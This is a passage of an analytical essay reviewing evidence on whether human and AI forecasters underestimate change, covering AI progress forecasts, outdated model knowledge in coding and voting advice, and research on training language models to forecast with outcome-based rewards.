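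The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they didn't expect too little change in every field.

AI researchers' forecasts have been off by even more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054.

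### How Todd chose his cases

Todd's scoring is more mixed than Alexander suggests when he links to Todd's article as "a long list of other failures". Todd had three main sources: numbers from an article he published in March 2025, the LEAP questions he had answered himself, and forecasts by other people, including the survey of researchers. These aren't a random sample of forecasts about AI, or even of LEAP's questions. Todd also wrote the article in October 2026, six weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, when anyone looking back would have found plenty of forecasts that were too low.

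His examples also include accurate forecasts. He judges that about three of the numbers in his 2025 article were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of his five LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and he thinks the common prediction that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment was correct. His forecast of AI companies' revenue may even turn out to be too high.

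The two LEAP forecasts he missed were both far too low. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most other panel members had forecast even lower scores on both tests.

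Two misses in five forecasts are weak evidence of bias by themselves. If Todd meant his ranges to contain 80% of outcomes, at least two of the five would miss 26% of the time. Better reasons to suspect a bias are that both misses were in the same direction and that more cautious forecasters missed by more.

### Where forecasters were right or expected too much

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. These were the main numerical results:

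| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
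| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too high and three were clearly too low. OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath to 72% and 24% while the survey was still open, so some forecasters had better information. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

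Both Todd's list and Epoch's review include FrontierMath. The forecasters in Epoch's review correctly predicted the score at the end of 2025, while most of the LEAP panel, answering months later, expected a lower score than that at the end of 2026. Unless the two projects counted scores differently, the gap came from the forecasters rather than the evidence available to them. Epoch's group came mostly from the newsletter and social media followers of AI Digest, which ran the survey, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. People with such expectations will seem accurate in any year of fast progress. But within the group, those who expected such machines sooner did no better than the rest.

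Enthusiasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely quickly. Two members of the project, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that to 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd.

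Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger overshoot in real work. Forecasters often measure AI by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. Naam compared such estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times too long, and those from *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. But succeeding on tidy test problems is different from succeeding on messy office work, so a forecast can be right about the first and far too high for the second. Anyone who claims that forecasters underestimate "AI progress" therefore has to specify which they mean.

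Low forecasts have often been right, too. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), the crowd gave a 1% chance of this happening by July 2025, and it didn't happen. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast for the whole of that year, which was wrong. As late as spring 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* gave a 37% chance that AI would solve two or more of a list of open problems by 1 May, and it solved at most one. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so low forecasts had become badly wrong within a few months.

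Alexander once judged the experts more favorably. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, he looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace "just right".

### How much a miss proves

Some experts, Alexander reports, deny that forecasters have any special problem with AI. A single miss at 5% is too little to refute them.

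Suppose we think it equally likely that forecasters are well calibrated about AI and that events they give a 5% chance actually happen 20% of the time. If we had chosen the Millennium question in advance, the proof would be four times as likely under the second possibility, so our confidence in a bias should rise from 50% to 80%, which is still far from conclusive.

A missed forecast is weaker evidence of bias if somebody picked the example because it was a miss. If forecasters give each of 20 independent events a 5% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 64% if the forecasters are sound and 99% if they are biased. Learning that there was at least one miss should therefore raise our confidence that they are biased only from 50% to about 61%.

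Several misses would be much stronger evidence. If the forecasters are well calibrated, the chance that five or more of the 20 events happen is about one in 400. That figure assumes the events are independent, but a better training method could improve AI's mathematics and programming and raise revenue at the same time.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress speeds up, and each event has a 41% chance if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Each event still has a 5% chance overall (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), but five or more events will happen nearly 10% of the time, even though every forecast was sound. So the many misses of 2025 and 2026 may reflect only one or two independent surprises. The 2022 Olympiad forecast adds more evidence than another missed test score from 2026 would, because forecasters made it before the recent speed-up and in different circumstances.

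Overall, the evidence suggests that superforecasters, at least, do tend to underestimate AI's abilities. It doesn't support Alexander's "every year" claim for all forecasters, since Epoch's group forecast 2025 fairly well.

### Why people and models might expect too little

Out-of-date knowledge of AI explains some of the misses. For Epoch's revenue question, we can separate the effect of the old figure from that of the growth people expected. The survey's $4.7 billion figure relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall, and underestimated growth for the rest.

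In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. A forecaster who gave 5% in August had less excuse than one who gave 5% in June, before this news was available.

Some forecasters may have known little about AI to begin with. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* discounts the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts partly for that reason, and partly because they earned the title by predicting political events a short time ahead.

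Forecasters may also rely on base rates from fields that move more slowly. Mayland noted that the Millennium problems had been open for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, which implies a chance of a little under 1% a year that any of the six remaining problems is solved. Counting only the years since the prizes began gives about 4% a year. For the second half of 2026, these rates give chances of about 0.4% and 2%. The forecasters' 5% was higher than either, so they seem to have allowed for AI, but too little.

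Mayland's own forecast for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, mainly because he gave weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival company did it about 20 months later. Todd found a similar pattern among AI company leaders, who were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

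AI forecasters also rely on base rates from slow past progress. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten described asking a FutureSearch system for the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, citing 50 years of failed vaccine research, and called the goal extremely ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration". The question did not rule out such an acceleration. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement among the three is only mildly reassuring, because all of them may have assumed that medicine will keep advancing at its usual pace.

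Todd blames his early misses on how he extended trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new, but the faster rate continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect the 10% score to rise only to 12%. Extending exponential growth would have helped here, although it led capable models to make large errors in the simulated epidemics.

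Models may also defer to human forecasts. Suppose that in June 2026 an AI system had found the Metaculus forecast of a 26.5% chance before 2030, and assumed that the chance was the same every year. It would have given about 4% for the rest of 2026 without considering the mathematics involved in a proof. Alexander reports 5%, which is so close that we can't tell from that figure whether the AI forecasters made their own judgement. A model could also defer without searching, because it learns from text in which researchers put such a proof decades away.

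A training cutoff can't fully explain errors that well-informed people also make. The experts on the LEAP panel knew the date and could read the news every day, yet most of them still underestimated AI progress. Without a cutoff, a model would do no better than they did unless it reasoned better from the same facts. The cutoff can explain at most how much worse a model does than informed people forecasting on the same day.

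For example, suppose that people gave the Millennium proof a 5% chance and a model without search gave it 2%. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the people would score 3.0 and the model 3.9, so less than a quarter of the model's penalty could come from its lack of recent news. To measure the real gap, researchers would need separate forecasts from people and models on the same question and date, but Alexander's 5% combines the two.

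## Plans and advice built on an outdated picture of the world

People often ask a chatbot what to do rather than how likely something is. They ask which software to build on, how to register to vote or what to study. The answer depends on a forecast that usually goes unstated. If a model advises someone to build a business around a tax relief, the advice depends on the relief lasting as long as the business needs it. If the model gave the chance of repeal as 0%, that number would look odd enough to question.

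A search should show whether the relief has already ended, but not whether it will end in the third year of the plan. Most of the measurements cover facts that were already out of date.

### Old software

Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people wrote and keep revising. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs code on its own, has to choose a version of each library it uses, and it may choose one that appeared in its training data.

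*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten models. For at least nine of them, the vulnerable versions they specified most often included the same releases of the Python libraries Django, Requests and Flask. The paper's explanation is that a release from years before the cutoff appears in much more training text than a recent one, and people have had longer to find its security flaws. This can't explain every case, since the Django release, 6.0.1, was only a few months old when the paper came out. Where the explanation is right, the model's picture of the world is older than its cutoff, and switching to another model won't help much.

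That picture may also mix information from several years. A deprecated function is one that a library's makers have replaced and may later remove. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 generated were to deprecated functions. That model is very old, but the paper's own example is still informative. Of five completions of the same piece of code, one used a deprecated function, one used its replacement and three took other approaches. The model had learned from code written at different times and could reproduce either version.

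Agents can also choose a vulnerable library version when a safe one is available. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared the library changes that agents and people proposed to software projects. Agents introduced a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, more often than people did. A safe version already existed for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83% of people's, so people overlook safe versions too.

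A security guide for AI coding assistants recommends telling the agent to "prefer the latest stable release". *YUL* (2026) calls this instruction weak because the agent may still use an old version. The paper's system looks up the latest release and stops the agent from writing an older one into the project. This corrects the agent's outdated knowledge of the latest version, but that release will also be old within a year or so, so a long project also needs a plan for updates.

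Web search helps less reliably than such a check. According to *BeyondSWE* (2026), search engines often return user help pages when an agent needs source code, and the agent may not recognise that the page lacks the detail it needs. Models can also favour recent text too much. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) asked seven older models to rank passages by relevance, changing only the passages' dates. All seven favoured passages with newer dates, which moved the average year of the top ten results forward by up to 4.8 years. So a model may remember an old method and still prefer the document that looks newest.

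Sometimes the outdated assumption comes from the user. Programmers often give agents a file of instructions for working on a project. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents with a file containing a test command for a folder that no longer exists. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one of the agent's attempts to run tests ran none, and the coding program, Claude Code, did not flag any of these attempts as errors. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet, the agent's first check of its repair was one of these empty tests. That never happened in 40 runs with a corrected file. The agents still fixed the bug, but it took them more work, and they did not reliably tell the user that the instructions were wrong.

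### When to check a fact again

A model can treat the world as fixed even within one conversation. Suppose an agent finds an available hotel room, and the user returns later to book it. If the room has a 2% chance of selling each hour, the chance that it is gone is about 0.3% after ten minutes and 62% after two days. A sensible agent would rely on its first search after ten minutes but search again after two days.

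Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on decisions like this. Their dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from stock prices to archived records. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent can answer from an earlier result or by using a tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, varying the time before the last question, and asked people what the agent should do. They kept the 3,016 of 5,592 versions on which people clearly preferred one choice.

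The score averages how often the model checked again when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. A model that never checks scores 50%, as does one that always checks, which gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps led most models to check more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Most models also checked more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they used the number of messages to judge how much time had passed. Reasoning barely helped the Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

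The models Cheng and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, were poor at judging which facts go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues say that agents assume an unchanging situation by default. That describes the OpenAI and Qwen models, which seldom checked again when they had no timestamps, but not two small models from Mistral and Meta, which checked almost every time. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed examples of when to check helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and further training on such decisions greatly improved several small open models.

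TicToc scores agents against human preferences, so its results don't show how often the agents' old information was wrong. Measuring that requires questions with known answers.

### Voting rules

Voting rules are a good test because they change between elections and an outdated answer can keep someone from voting. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the day before the US midterm elections in November 2026, on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*; summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three,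 Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there and on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI objected that "the experiment described" was designed to produce a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. OpenAI seems to have been referring to a separate NPR test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to recommend candidates.

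The 13.9% doesn't separate outdated answers, such as a deadline from 2024, from answers that were wrong for other reasons, such as an invented deadline.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, do separate them. In June 2026, they asked six chatbots, with web search available, 15 ordinary voting questions about each of ten states. Of the answers in English, 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate in other ways and 16% were incomplete or unclear. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated answers 20% of the time. The researchers chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed, so the national rate is probably lower.

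Some of the outdated answers concerned rules that had changed well before the test:

| State | Outdated answer | Rule in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to resolve a mismatched signature | Five calendar days |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over |
| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can invalidate a postal ballot | A date error alone can't |

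Arizona's deadline for the election on Tuesday 3 November was Sunday 8 November. Five of the six chatbots gave the old rule, and a voter who followed it could have waited until Tuesday 10 November and been two days late.

The Minnesota rule changed in 2024, probably before the training data of any of these models ended. If so, the models could have learned the new rule, so missing news after the cutoff can't fully explain their errors. As with the software libraries, older text may have outweighed newer text. For Arizona, de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find online.

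Searching seems to help. Answers without citations, which the chatbot probably wrote without searching, were complete only about a third of the time, compared with 63% of all answers in English and Spanish. But the chatbots controlled when they searched, so the questions or the language may explain some of the difference.

Another study suggests that chatbots are improving. The nonprofit States United ran follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026 and found that two chatbots' error rates had fallen to zero, according to CyberScoop. The answers were still often incomplete, and ChatGPT left candidates out of 89% of its lists for governors' primaries. De la Fuente and colleagues did find errors in all three states, perhaps because many of their questions were about unusual or recently changed rules.

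Companies can also supply the current rules directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced a partnership with Democracy Works to display voting information when American users ask for it. This should correct many outdated answers, but it won't necessarily help someone planning further ahead. Arizona's rule of five calendar days applies only to elections from 2024 to 2026. If a chatbot gives the current deadline to a group training volunteers for 2028, it should also tell them that the rule is temporary, because the deadline may be different by then.

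### Preferring the default is not predicting it

A model might also recommend the present arrangement because it favours whatever a person already has. Psychologists call this status quo bias, and it doesn't require any belief about the future. A model with this bias could advise a customer to keep their electricity contract even while expecting the supplier to withdraw it next year. A model without the bias could still assume that prices will never change, and advise switching because a rival is cheaper today.

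*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for the preference for the status quo. In the main test, models considered 32 everyday decisions between two options and gave the probability that one option was better for the person concerned. In some versions, the prompt described one option as the person's current arrangement or as the choice already filled in on a form, and said this was due to chance. Switching cost nothing.

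The effect of a label is the probability a model gives an option with the label, minus the probability it gives the same option when the other option has the label. If those probabilities are 54% and 50%, the effect is four percentage points. Jhang found no confirmed effect of either label. But a recommendation from an informed adviser changed the answers by more than five points in every model, so the models did respond to relevant information.

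The result doesn't prove that these models have no preference for defaults, because the study could have missed a small one. The prompts also made the labels easy to ignore. In real life, people usually have a reason for their current arrangement, and a model might reasonably treat that arrangement as evidence of what suits them. Jhang cites one earlier study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo. This experiment contains no forecasts, so it can't show whether models expect things to stay the same.

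### A five-year plan

There is little evidence about how good models' long-range advice on careers, investments or policy is, partly because the technology is so new. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so even the first five-year plans it wrote won't end until November 2027.

The closest evidence on careers is *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models repeatedly rank AI first when people ask for recommendations in several domains. This doesn't look like advice that assumes the world will stay as it was before the AI boom. The preference for AI could come from extrapolating the boom too far or from enthusiastic training text. The study compares AI with today's alternatives, so it doesn't show whether someone who follows the advice will be better off in five years.

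An invented example shows how much an unstated assumption may matter. A workshop can buy a machine for €100,000 that will save €30,000 a year while an energy subsidy lasts and €5,000 a year without it. It could instead rent a simpler machine that saves €8,000 a year after rent, with or without the subsidy. We ignore interest and resale value.

A plan that takes the subsidy for granted favors buying, because buying gains €50,000 (5 × €30,000 − €100,000) and renting gains €40,000.

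Now suppose the plan states a 15% chance that the subsidy will end after each year. The chance that it will end before the fifth year is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. On average, the subsidy will last for

1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + 0.85⁴ ≈ 3.71

of the five years. The machine saves €5,000 in every year and another €25,000 in each year with the subsidy, so the average gain from buying is 5 × €5,000 + 3.71 × €25,000 − €100,000, or about €17,700. Renting is now much better:

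| What happens to the subsidy | Gain from buying | Gain from renting |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts all five years | €50,000 | €40,000 |
| It has a 15% chance of ending after each year | €17,700 on average | €40,000 |
| It ends after one year | −€50,000 | €40,000 |
| It had already ended when the workshop asked | −€75,000 | €40,000 |

The loss in the last row comes from an outdated fact, and a search would prevent it. In the other rows the model has today's facts right, and only a forecast can help.

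A rough forecast is enough. Buying and renting are equally good on average if the chance that the subsidy ends is about 4% a year. A useful plan would tell the owner to buy only if they think the chance is lower. The owner may know more about local politics than the model does, but can't use that knowledge if the plan never mentions the subsidy.

Expecting too much change also costs money. If the true chance is 2% a year, buying gains about €45,100 on average, and an owner who rents because the model forecast 15% gives up about €5,100.

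## Can models be trained to anticipate change?

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it for accurate predictions. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their models improved on questions that resolve within days or a few months. There is much less evidence that this training teaches a model to anticipate structural breaks, partly because few of the training questions involve one.

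### Learning from outcomes

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps clearly.

They start by choosing a past date and collecting news published up to then. An automated process uses that news to write a yes-or-no question about something that became known later. The model reads the question and the old news, reasons, and gives a probability. It does this four times, usually with different answers because its output is partly random. A separate model, which can read later news but can't see the forecasts, then works out what happened. The event is already over, so nobody has to wait for the outcome, but it must have happened after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff, or the answer could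 be in its training data.

Each forecast p earns a reward of ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. Training then compares each reward with the average for the four:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The reasoning behind forecasts with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and the reasoning behind the others becomes less likely.

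Suppose the question is whether a government will fall within a month, and the four forecasts are 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%:

| Forecast | Reward if it falls | Advantage if it falls | Reward if it survives | Advantage if it survives | Average advantage if the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3.00 | −1.04 | −0.05 | +0.17 | +0.05 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.35 | −0.11 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| 20% | −1.61 | +0.35 | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
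| 40% | −0.92 | +1.04 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.16 |

If the government falls, training reinforces the 40% forecast most, even though 10% was the right answer. Over many governments with a 10% chance of falling, the 10% forecast does best. The method therefore needs enough questions for luck to average out.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much luck in the outcomes affects training, using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One small model was rewarded for getting close to the right answer. Another was rewarded for getting close to a random draw based on that answer, so an answer of 30 became 100 with a 30% chance and 0 otherwise. After training, the first model got about 75% of its answers right and the second about 65%. A third model, rewarded only for correct formatting, got about 67.5%, so the random feedback was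 worse than no feedback on the answers. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, they settled on answering 50% every time.

Training on Polymarket prices worked better than training on outcomes. The forecasts of Levy's small models ended up closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were. But a model trained this way learns to match traders' beliefs, so if traders underestimate the chance of an abrupt change, the model will too.

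### How a technical default could teach status quo bias

In a note added in October 2026, Levy said that a detail of the algorithm had weakened the results on outcomes. The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary. In the example above, the rewards vary about four times as much if the government falls as if it survives. Dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the extra weight of a rare fall, so the forecast with the highest average advantage is 5% instead of 10%.

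Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability towards which this division pushes a model. For a yes-or-no question with a true chance q, and a large group of forecasts, it is approximately

(q / σ₁) / (q / σ₁ + (1 − q) / σ₀)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ is the same if it doesn't. In the example, q is 10%, σ₁ is 0.77 and σ₀ is 0.18, which gives about 2.5%. So a routine choice in the algorithm could train a model to estimate the chance of a change at a quarter of its true value.

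The effect depends on how the forecasts are spread and can reverse. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme, although the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as without it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues left the division out of their final method, and so did *Future-as-Label*.

### What outcome training has achieved

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast about as accurately as o1, a much stronger OpenAI model of the time. Later studies changed the questions the model has to answer and what it reads. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) generated questions from news articles and asked for names and places instead of yes or no. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) let the model search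 for its own evidence during training. *AlphaBet* does this too, and has the model forecast each event at several dates.

| Study | Training questions | Model | Time from forecast to outcome | Result on later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025 | Qwen3-32B | Days to several weeks | Brier score on Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179 |
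| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183, from news up to April 2025 | Qwen3-8B | At least a month after the latest article supplied | Accuracy and calibration competitive with much larger commercial models |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 from Polymarket | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7 to 90 days | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128; Brier score of 0.254 |
| *AlphaBet* | 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026 | GLM-4.5-Air | From under 3 days to over 14 | Brier score, summed over all the options, improved from 0.731 to 0.626 |

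(Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and how often the events happen.)

The *Future-as-Label* result is the most striking. The trained model also beat an untrained Qwen3 model seven times its size, which scored 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained small model lowered its score only to 0.239, so training did more than average out noise. Lightning Rod Labs, which produced the study, offers the tools that generated the study's data and so has an interest in the method.

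The model's original training data may also have included some of the answers to the *Future-as-Label* tests, which begin in February 2025. Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff. Its parameters date from April 2025, so they tested their own model only on events from May 2025 onwards. The original data probably didn't include many of the *Future-as-Label* answers, since the model did barely better before its further training than answering 50% every time.

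Chandak and colleagues used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as whom Ukraine's parliament would choose as the new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model answers with a name and a probability that the name is right. The researchers had to filter the questions because many gave away the answer, and training on those made the model worse. The reward also had to combine correctness with a version of the Brier score. Calibration suffered when they rewarded only correct answers, and the model explored too little on hard questions when they used only the Brier component.

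An open-ended question makes a model think of the possibilities itself, but it can still reveal that a change is coming. The Ukrainian question reveals that there will be a new prime minister, so a model can learn from it to judge who will take over, but not how likely a change was in the first place.

The trained model in *Do Your Own Research* scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256 (lower is better). Both did worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the set included only those that traders priced between 10% and 90%. Training led the model to submit a forecast almost every time, up from 79% of the time, and to search less often.

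In *AlphaBet*, a model trained to forecast each event from several dates did better than a copy trained on one date per event. Its Brier score was better by 0.017 within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 more than 14 days ahead. The copy had the same number of training updates but saw only about a quarter as many combinations of event and date, so the more varied data may explain the difference. The larger gain at longer horizons is encouraging, but two weeks is a short time in which to expect a structural break.

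Most of *AlphaBet*'s improvement over the untrained model came from giving better probabilities rather than finding better evidence. The researchers gave the articles that each version had found to the same set of models, and those models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with *AlphaBet*'s articles. When both versions read the same articles, *AlphaBet* scored about 0.06 better. It scored 0.035 better even without articles, so part of what it learned must be general habits, such as how confident to be when it knows little.

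### What the choice of reward changes

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five different rewards on 7,076 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days. All five rewards are "proper", which means a forecaster gets the highest average reward by giving the true probability. They differ in how heavily they penalize particular errors.

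The logarithmic score is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about small probabilities, as the earlier example of rare catastrophes showed. Training on it therefore penalizes a model more for confusing a 1% chance with a 5% chance, a distinction that matters when forecasting rare changes.

Two of the other rewards come from a family that lets a developer choose where errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes probabilities near 50%. These were the results on 965 other questions:

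| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |

The two rewards most sensitive to low probabilities, the logarithmic score and Beta(2,8), produced the best calibration, and Beta(8,8) produced the worst of the five. This fits the theory, but the researchers trained only one model for most of the rewards, and some of the small differences could be due to chance. They also don't give separate results for rare events.

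The last column matters most for anticipating change, and it shows that the trained models became only slightly better at telling which events would happen. The overall level of their probabilities improved most. Only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, and all the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one did. This suited the test questions, of which 28.5% resolved Yes. But a model that has learned how often things happened in one period will be wrong if the frequency changes.

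### Do trained models learn to expect breaks?

These models are trained on few breaks. If each question concerns something with a 10% yearly chance of a break, as in the tournament example, only about 30 of 5,000 three-week questions will involve one. A single war or market crash could cause most of those breaks.

The questions also come from a short period, because they have to postdate the model's cutoff. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a recession. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a model to rely on base rates and to write reasoning that justifies an outcome instead of weighing the evidence available at the time.

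*AlphaBet* gives a little evidence that the gains from training can last when the world changes. Its training dates end in February 2026 and its tests run from March to May, just after the war between Iran, Israel and the United States began. The trained model still did much better than the untrained version. But it could read news about the war, and the published scores don't separate out the questions the war affected.

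Training a model on outcomes doesn't necessarily correct what it assumes about the present either. Afifi and colleagues reproduce their trained model's reasoning about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The forecast date was 11 June 2026, yet the model searched for Trump's "2024 campaign" positions and listed the result of that election as uncertain. Its probability fell to 8%, then rose to 75% after it found an April 2026 article about negotiations with Iran. It then noted that the question required Trump to attend in person, and submitted 20%.

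The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast scored well, better than Claude Opus 4.5's 35%. A reward based on the final probability would reinforce the whole chain of reasoning, including the part that started from the wrong year. This is only one example, but it shows how a model can keep an outdated picture of the world through training meant to improve its forecasts.

The best results on rarer events come from Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast whether an index of supply disruption for a country or product would jump the following month. A jump meant a rise of more than one standard deviation of past monthly changes, which happened in 10.4% of the 452 test cases.

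| Forecaster | Brier score | Jumps among its 46 highest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 16 |
| Past frequency of jumps, every time | 0.095 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 4 |
| Untrained GPT-OSS-120B | 0.143 | 6 |

(The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.)

The trained model identified some of the jumps in advance, but GPT-5's most confident warnings were no better than picking cases at random. GPT-5 also seems to have predicted too much change. Its calibration error was 0.130, and probabilities that were too low could account for at most 0.104 of that, because only 10.4% of cases had a jump.

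It is less clear that the trained model learned to use the news. The model could also see the latest index values, and an index that has just jumped may be more likely to fall back than to jump again. A simple statistical forecast from those values would have shown how much the news added, but the study doesn't include one. The researchers also excluded data from before 2022 to avoid the upheaval of COVID-19, the clearest structural break in the data. The study therefore tested only whether a model can forecast jumps within a fairly stable system.

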